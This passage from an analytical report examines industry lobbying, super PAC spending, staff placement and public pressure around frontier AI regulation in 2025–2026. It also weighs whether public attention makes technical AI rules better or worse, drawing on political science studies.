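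Much of this money was spent lobbying on subjects other than testing or licensing models. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, lists the subjects each company lobbied on. Nvidia's included 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls. Anthropic's included children's online safety and who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI's were the closest to frontier rules and included security assessments of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

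The forms give the subject and the offices contacted, but not what the lobbyist wanted, so OpenAI could have asked for a tougher assessment or a weaker one. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, while its chief executive was touring the world calling for regulation.

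Safety organisations and civil society also lobby, but on a smaller scale. In 2023, 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington had industry clients or employers, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Access was very unequal, though these figures don't indicate which meetings affected policy.

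### Campaign money

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules instead of state ones | Stricter rules |
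| Best-known backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's House primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

According to NOTUS, $50 million of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future raised in 2025 came from Brockman, his wife, Andreessen and Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million. Andreessen and Horowitz added $25 million in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic said the gift must not be spent on elections, though such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

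Between these two networks, the one that wanted stricter rules reported spending more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants AI regulated, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, which is wrong for the two networks but closer to the truth for tech donors as a whole. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Meta set aside another $65 million for state races, according to a New York Times figure quoted in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

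The success rates in the table are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records five days before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. When the groups did take risks, their candidates often lost. Two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a safely Republican state, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

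Donors mostly backed candidates who already agreed with them. Public First moved $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047 two years before. It also backed Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE draft, who had already introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks. The best test of influence would instead be a politician who changed position after getting the money. In one well-documented case, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

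The Bores race may have worked differently. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and his defeat showed other legislators that sponsoring such a bill could hurt them politically. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who told WIRED that this was intimidation. If it worked, legislators would decide not to introduce bills, and no record would show it. But the victory also provoked such strong objections from OpenAI's employees that Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million.

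Groups also need fewer legislators on their side to stop a law than to pass one. For example, 41 senators can block most bills. Leading the Future's spokesman made much the same point after the election.

### Placing staff in government

Companies hire officials who know how rules are made. One of Wei's interviewees mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. Other interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry. He then co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a clause in the AI Act that would have exempted the company.

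Foundations and companies also pay for people to work inside government, usually as fellows for a year or two. Congressional offices have little money for technical staff, so free experts appeal to them. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

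Critics said the Horizon fellowships drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also said the fellows' network favoured licensing, which could help leading developers with ties to the funder. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not direct its fellows' work.

Both programmes raise the same problem, because a fellow can give honest advice and still share the funder's view of what matters. One of Wei's interviewees thought that extra technical staff made congressional offices less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation, which is roughly the opposite of what Horizon's critics feared. No public evidence links a clause in a frontier AI law to a funded fellow. Congress could make fellows' influence easier to study by publishing who pays each fellow and which bills they work on.

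There is clearer evidence of influence through personal access to the president than through any fellowship. Trump dropped the first draft order on frontier testing within hours of a phone call from David Sacks. Other people had also lobbied against the order, but the timing makes this one of the strongest cases for individual influence in the debate, and lobbying totals would not have predicted it.

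### Public pressure

Groups with little money can make an issue too politically risky to ignore. Children's groups and musicians helped do this in July 2025, when the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials saw AI executives as a political liability in October 2026. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending.

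Employees are especially credible because they know the technology and have something to lose. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Parts of this idea later appeared in bills, including the SAFE draft. The letter may have had influence, but nobody can say how much, because Amodei and others had taken up the idea in the meantime.

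The same uncertainty applies to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. His post drew 165 million views, according to the Townhall opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency. Such a bill normally takes longer than that to write, so the post probably affected its timing or audience more than its contents.

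### Refusing to cooperate

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Meta went further in 2024 by withholding a new version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 it refused to sign the Code of Practice. None of this led the EU to repeal the Act's duties. The threat to leave is hard to believe because leaving such a large market is expensive.

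Developers have more power where a government depends on their consent. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, for example, need it to get early access to models. None of Wei's interviewees named private threats as an important mechanism, but a company doesn't have to make a threat if officials already know what it could withhold. Governments have leverage too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

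### Why do developers ask for regulation?

Under Amodei's November plan, Congress would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued on the same day for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step.

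Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. He had already accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators in October 2025, and in August 2026 he compared pre-release testing to the queue at a vehicle licensing office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

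The argument about fixed costs is sound in general. Suppose audits and evaluators cost a company $20 million a year:

with revenue of $5 billion: $20 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.4%

with revenue of $50 million: $20 million ÷ $50 million = 40%

But it depends on which companies have to pay. The July version of the FRONTIER Act imposed its audit duty only on large developers, so makers of small custom models would have been exempt. Companies just behind the leaders have more reason to worry.

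Sacks also argued in September that if Anthropic and OpenAI think their unreleased models are too dangerous, they can slow down without a law, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He said that demanding their preferred rules in exchange for slowing down would look like "blackmail". Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply, and a sincere company would also want its rivals bound. He did confirm that Anthropic had delayed some releases and had put off the first stage of training its next model for six weeks, a real sacrifice but a small one compared with what the plan would require.

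Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to set the terms. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, which would benefit whichever company was ahead, Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's position is even harder to determine. Altman recommended licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he called approval before release disastrous. Brockman gave millions to a super PAC that opposes strict rules, then signed the November appeal for limits. They may have changed their minds as the models improved. They may also want a particular kind of rule, or their preferences may keep changing.

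Researchers have little evidence that technology companies usually seek rules to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they have rarely done so in recent decades, and few of Wei's interviewees mentioned this motive. The framework paper still opposes a central regulator, partly because lawyers, schools and health companies could capture it to protect themselves from AI.

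Motives also matter less than they seem to, because by Wei's definition a law that helps Anthropic is capture only if it harms the public. Anyone can check a law's clauses for such harm without knowing what Amodei wants, though there is no law to check yet. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the September appeals as meeting political resistance, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic.

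Sacks has interests too. He comes from venture capital, and venture firms would bear some of the costs of regulation through the companies they own. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), he also backed Innovation Council Action, a group that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and choose whom to oppose. Wei and colleagues observe that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests.

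### Safety organisations and their funders

Critics say the AI safety movement has its own conflict of interest. Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic and also fund organisations that want AI regulated. Townhall claims that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. It also says he led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement says Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part.

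The dispute centres on METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In September, Amodei named it as an example of a group whose staff should get desks and access badges at the laboratories. Sacks replied that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If Congress required outside evaluation, organisations that share donors with Anthropic might both examine the company and advise the agency supervising it. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest but not the one Sacks described.

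Groups that share donors can still take different positions. The Center for AI Safety had received grants from Open Philanthropy, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking legislators to weaken the bill. This is evidence against the idea that the funders were working for Anthropic.

Safety organisations gain from regulation in less obvious ways, through grants, jobs and authority. They also tend to recruit from the same small circle, so a regulator that relied on them could come to share their view of which risks matter. Wei and colleagues call it cultural capture when industry influences a regulator's views in this way. They recommend giving auditors funding that is independent of industry. Public funding would also make evaluators less dependent on a few donors.

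## Does public attention make technical rules better or worse?

People who want rules for frontier AI disagree about whether to involve the public. Some think voters are the only force strong enough to beat the industry's lobbyists. Others fear that voters' anger about jobs or electricity bills would produce bad rules for models.

### The case for settling the rules early

Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, makes the fullest argument for keeping frontier safety out of electoral politics for now. It has four premises and a conclusion:

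1. Once some aspect of AI becomes highly salient, voters and politicians judge it by how they feel about the economy, big technology companies or the president, and much less by the merits of a policy.
2. Those feelings change for reasons that AI specialists can neither predict nor control, so nobody can say beforehand what kind of policy will result.
3. Frontier safety rules need precision, and a clumsy rule can be worse than none. It might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, for example, where the public has less say over them.
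4. While few voters are watching, specialists from the industry and from the pro-regulation side can still compromise.
5. Advocates should therefore settle the frontier rules before the public takes an interest.

Leicht thinks publicity is useful on some AI issues. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs could never pass without it. Publicity is also effective at blocking proposals, as it was when the Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill in 2025. Nashville musicians and people afraid of extinction could oppose the ban together because they only had to agree that they disliked it. They are already struggling to agree on what a law should contain.

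Leicht compares seeking publicity to raising the variance of the outcome, which makes both very good and very bad laws more likely. Leicht accepts that this gamble makes sense to someone who thinks the present course will probably end in catastrophe. It makes much less sense to someone who thinks things are going tolerably well. People therefore disagree about this tactic partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

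There is good evidence for the first premise. When survey researchers asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons, only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay in favour of mobilising the public, describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. The lab gave 3,467 British adults material about different harms from AI and measured how willing they then were to act. On an index that put environmental harm at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. A mass movement about AI would probably consist mostly of people who joined for reasons other than model testing.

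The third and fourth premises are weaker, because specialists have had the time and privacy that Leicht wants for them and have still not written especially precise rules. The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap, and California's legislators rewrote key figures days before the final vote on SB 53.

Lavertu's research on Congress gives Leicht better support. Laws on subjects that voters follow leave fewer decisions to agencies, so if voters follow AI, legislators might write a test method or a threshold into the statute, where it would be hard to update. But a detailed law isn't necessarily a bad one.

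### Leicht's democratic concession

Leicht admits that this plan would delay the public's say, and writes that the objection "keeps me up, too". Under the plan, companies and safety groups could use their political spending to persuade candidates to talk about something else, which Leicht thinks is fairly easy with a politician who has not yet taken up the issue.

The defence is that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge what they did. Leicht would give them until at least the next presidential election. This defence works only if voters can find out what their representatives did. Voters can read the bills in Congress but not the secret federal framework for testing models.

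Leicht argues only for low public attention, which doesn't require secrecy. Few people outside the field noticed the European Commission's open consultation on its guidelines, but it led officials to correct a compute threshold. Specialists can often catch such mistakes without a public campaign, as long as they can see the text.

Voters apparently had not become interested in the technical content of frontier AI rules by the midterms, so specialists may still have some of the quiet that Leicht wants them to use.

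### The case for attention

Several well-known advocates want more public involvement, though they disagree about what the public should hear. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, helps run the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for a movement that includes worker organising and is focused on the ways the industry works against ordinary people.

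Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants advocates to talk bluntly about extinction. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls advising the people who drafted SB 1047 to be much more explicit about that threat and about the need for enforceable regulations. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most voters and policymakers have never heard of the risk, so advocates should start by telling them.

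Gabriel Alfour's organisation, ControlAI, has worked largely by talking to politicians directly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. This approach falls between mass campaigning and private negotiation, since politicians take public positions before most voters know about the subject.

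One argument for public attention is that organised business does best without it. The essay says that "money regularly wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones", and Culpepper's theory predicts the same. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, found that industry had disproportionate weight on the committees behind them. The reports contained little discussion of slowing or refusing AI adoption. This is some evidence that fewer options are considered when the public pays little attention, although the states might have reached the same view without industry's involvement.

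The essay also cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on American policy. The essay treats this as a finding about quiet politics. That is doubtful, because Gilens and Page took their questions from national opinion surveys, and pollsters rarely ask about subjects nobody has heard of. If citizens have little effect even on the subjects pollsters do ask about, publicity may help them less than the essay suggests.

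Another argument is that some laws pass only under public pressure. California's privacy law is an example. Campaigners were collecting signatures for a ballot measure when news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Legislators wrote and passed their own law in a week to keep the stricter measure off the ballot. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about 20 states have since passed similar ones. But Leicht fears laws written this quickly, and California's legislators had to correct drafting errors within months.

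Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar history. Public anger about the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a broad law on how platforms treat their users. Parliament has since debated repealing it and refused, and the government has made it stricter. Public support helped the law pass and survive, but it could not make the age checks work, because users can still get round them with a VPN, which hides their location.

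The third argument is about mistakes that outsiders can't see. Tran and colleagues cite research that found opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on studies that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest. Researchers could discover this because the comments on the rules were public. Outsiders can't run the same check on what AI companies told the White House about its draft framework, or on the evidence behind the June directive against Anthropic's models. This is a strong argument for publishing documents, whether or not millions of people read them.

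The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The essay for mobilisation accepts that the public shouldn't write regulations, and criticises a recent British AI bill for its loose, emotive definitions. It argues that voters should make the issue impossible to ignore and experts should draft the rules. Leicht's approach also depends on the threat of public anger, because companies have little reason to compromise in private unless they expect something worse later.

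Kak's account suggests that this threat already works. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Kak says widespread fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose all regulation, so they now try to steer it. On that view, public attention makes a law more likely, but companies still influence how it is drafted.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on other subjects. *When Politics Matters* (Baekgaard, Blom-Hansen and Serritzlew, 2015) compares the preferences of politicians and bureaucrats in Danish local government with the policies that resulted. The politicians' preferences prevailed over the bureaucrats' only in areas that were salient to the public.

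If AI policy works the same way, public attention would shift power from the staff of bodies such as CAISI and the AI Office to elected politicians. That would increase democratic control, but it could make the rules less precise if the staff understand the subject better. The Danish result doesn't show which effect matters more, and a town's choices about schools or roads are very different from designing a test for dangerous models.

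Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years. A random sample matters here because journalists and scholars tend to write about the famous fights. Grouping the issues by the attention they got from the media and government gives these results:

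| Salience | Issues | Policy changed within four years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| High | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Very high | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Policy changed more often on the salient issues, but the sample is small, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The prospect of policy change could also have drawn the attention, since reporters pay more attention to a bill that looks likely to pass.

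The president's position predicted the outcome much better. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Public attention to frontier AI may therefore achieve little in Congress unless it also changes the White House's position.

In the same research, business won nine of 16 fights against alliances of citizen groups with unions or professional associations, and lost seven. This count mixes obscure issues with famous ones, so it doesn't show whether business did better when the public wasn't paying attention. The most reliable advantage was defending existing policy, so companies that oppose a frontier AI law have that advantage where none exists.

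In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord studied rulemaking by American federal agencies, which is closer to setting thresholds and test methods. The study covered 31 proposed rules on which a group had organised at least 100 form letters, and 45 on which the same organisations had commented without such a campaign. Coders read what each coalition had asked for, compared the draft rule with the final one, and scored the result from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted).

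Judge-Lord found little evidence that pressure campaigns help. For coalitions representing private interests, a campaign went with a score about 0.45 points higher, a difference too uncertain to rely on. For public interest coalitions it went with a lower score:

0.45 − 1.49 = −1.04

This probably doesn't mean that campaigns backfire. Public interest groups also run them to recruit members and donors, so they often campaign when they expect to lose, whereas businesses usually campaign only when they think it will work. Supporting the agency's draft was the strongest predictor of success, worth about 1.5 points. Officials have usually chosen their direction by the time the public can comment.

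Officials also have reasons to discount form letters. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency staff, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. A campaign for tighter AI evaluations would probably need thousands of supporters and also experts who could supply replacement text.

Public pressure can still work by changing what politicians are willing to do. When the FTC proposed a "do not call" list to stop telemarketers, its staff expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people wrote in to support the list. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response had "scared off" those members, and Congress wrote the agency's authority into law the following year. But either side can gain from a larger audience, as Schattschneider argued. In earlier fights over used cars and funerals, dealers and undertakers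 roused Congress, and the agency had to back down.

### Passing a rule is not the same as designing it well

Public attention could affect whether a rule passes, how strict it is and how well its design serves its purpose. Advocates on both sides often treat these as one question, although a rule can be strict without being well designed, or the reverse. Research covers the three effects very unevenly.

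| Study | Whether a rule passes | How strict it is | How well it is designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Yes | Only the size of the change, in either direction | No |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | No | Only whose preferences prevail | No |
| Judge-Lord | No, the sample contains only finished rules | Only whether the text moved as a coalition asked | No |
| Lavertu | No, the sample contains only enacted laws | No | Only how much a law leaves to agencies |

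None of these studies tests Leicht's central claim, that public attention makes rules less precise and therefore worse, or the opposite claim, that public scrutiny improves their design. To test either claim, researchers would need a measure of a rule's quality that doesn't depend on who won the policy debate. For a compute threshold, they could count the dangerous models it missed and the harmless ones it covered. For an evaluation requirement, they could check whether the tests had found the failures that later caused incidents.

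For AI, the evidence is mixed on whether public attention helps rules pass or makes them stricter. Publicity helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws but did not get SB 1047 enacted. The federal bills became stricter in late 2026 as attention grew, though the election result explains part of that.

There is almost no evidence yet on how public attention affects the design of the rules, because most of them are new. Illinois may provide an early test. It passed its law when voters were paying more attention, and it was the only state to keep a requirement for outside evaluation. Researchers will be able to compare the evaluators' findings with what the same companies publish about the same models under California's law. If the evaluators find serious problems that the companies left out, that will show the requirement is useful, but not that Illinois kept it because of public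 attention.
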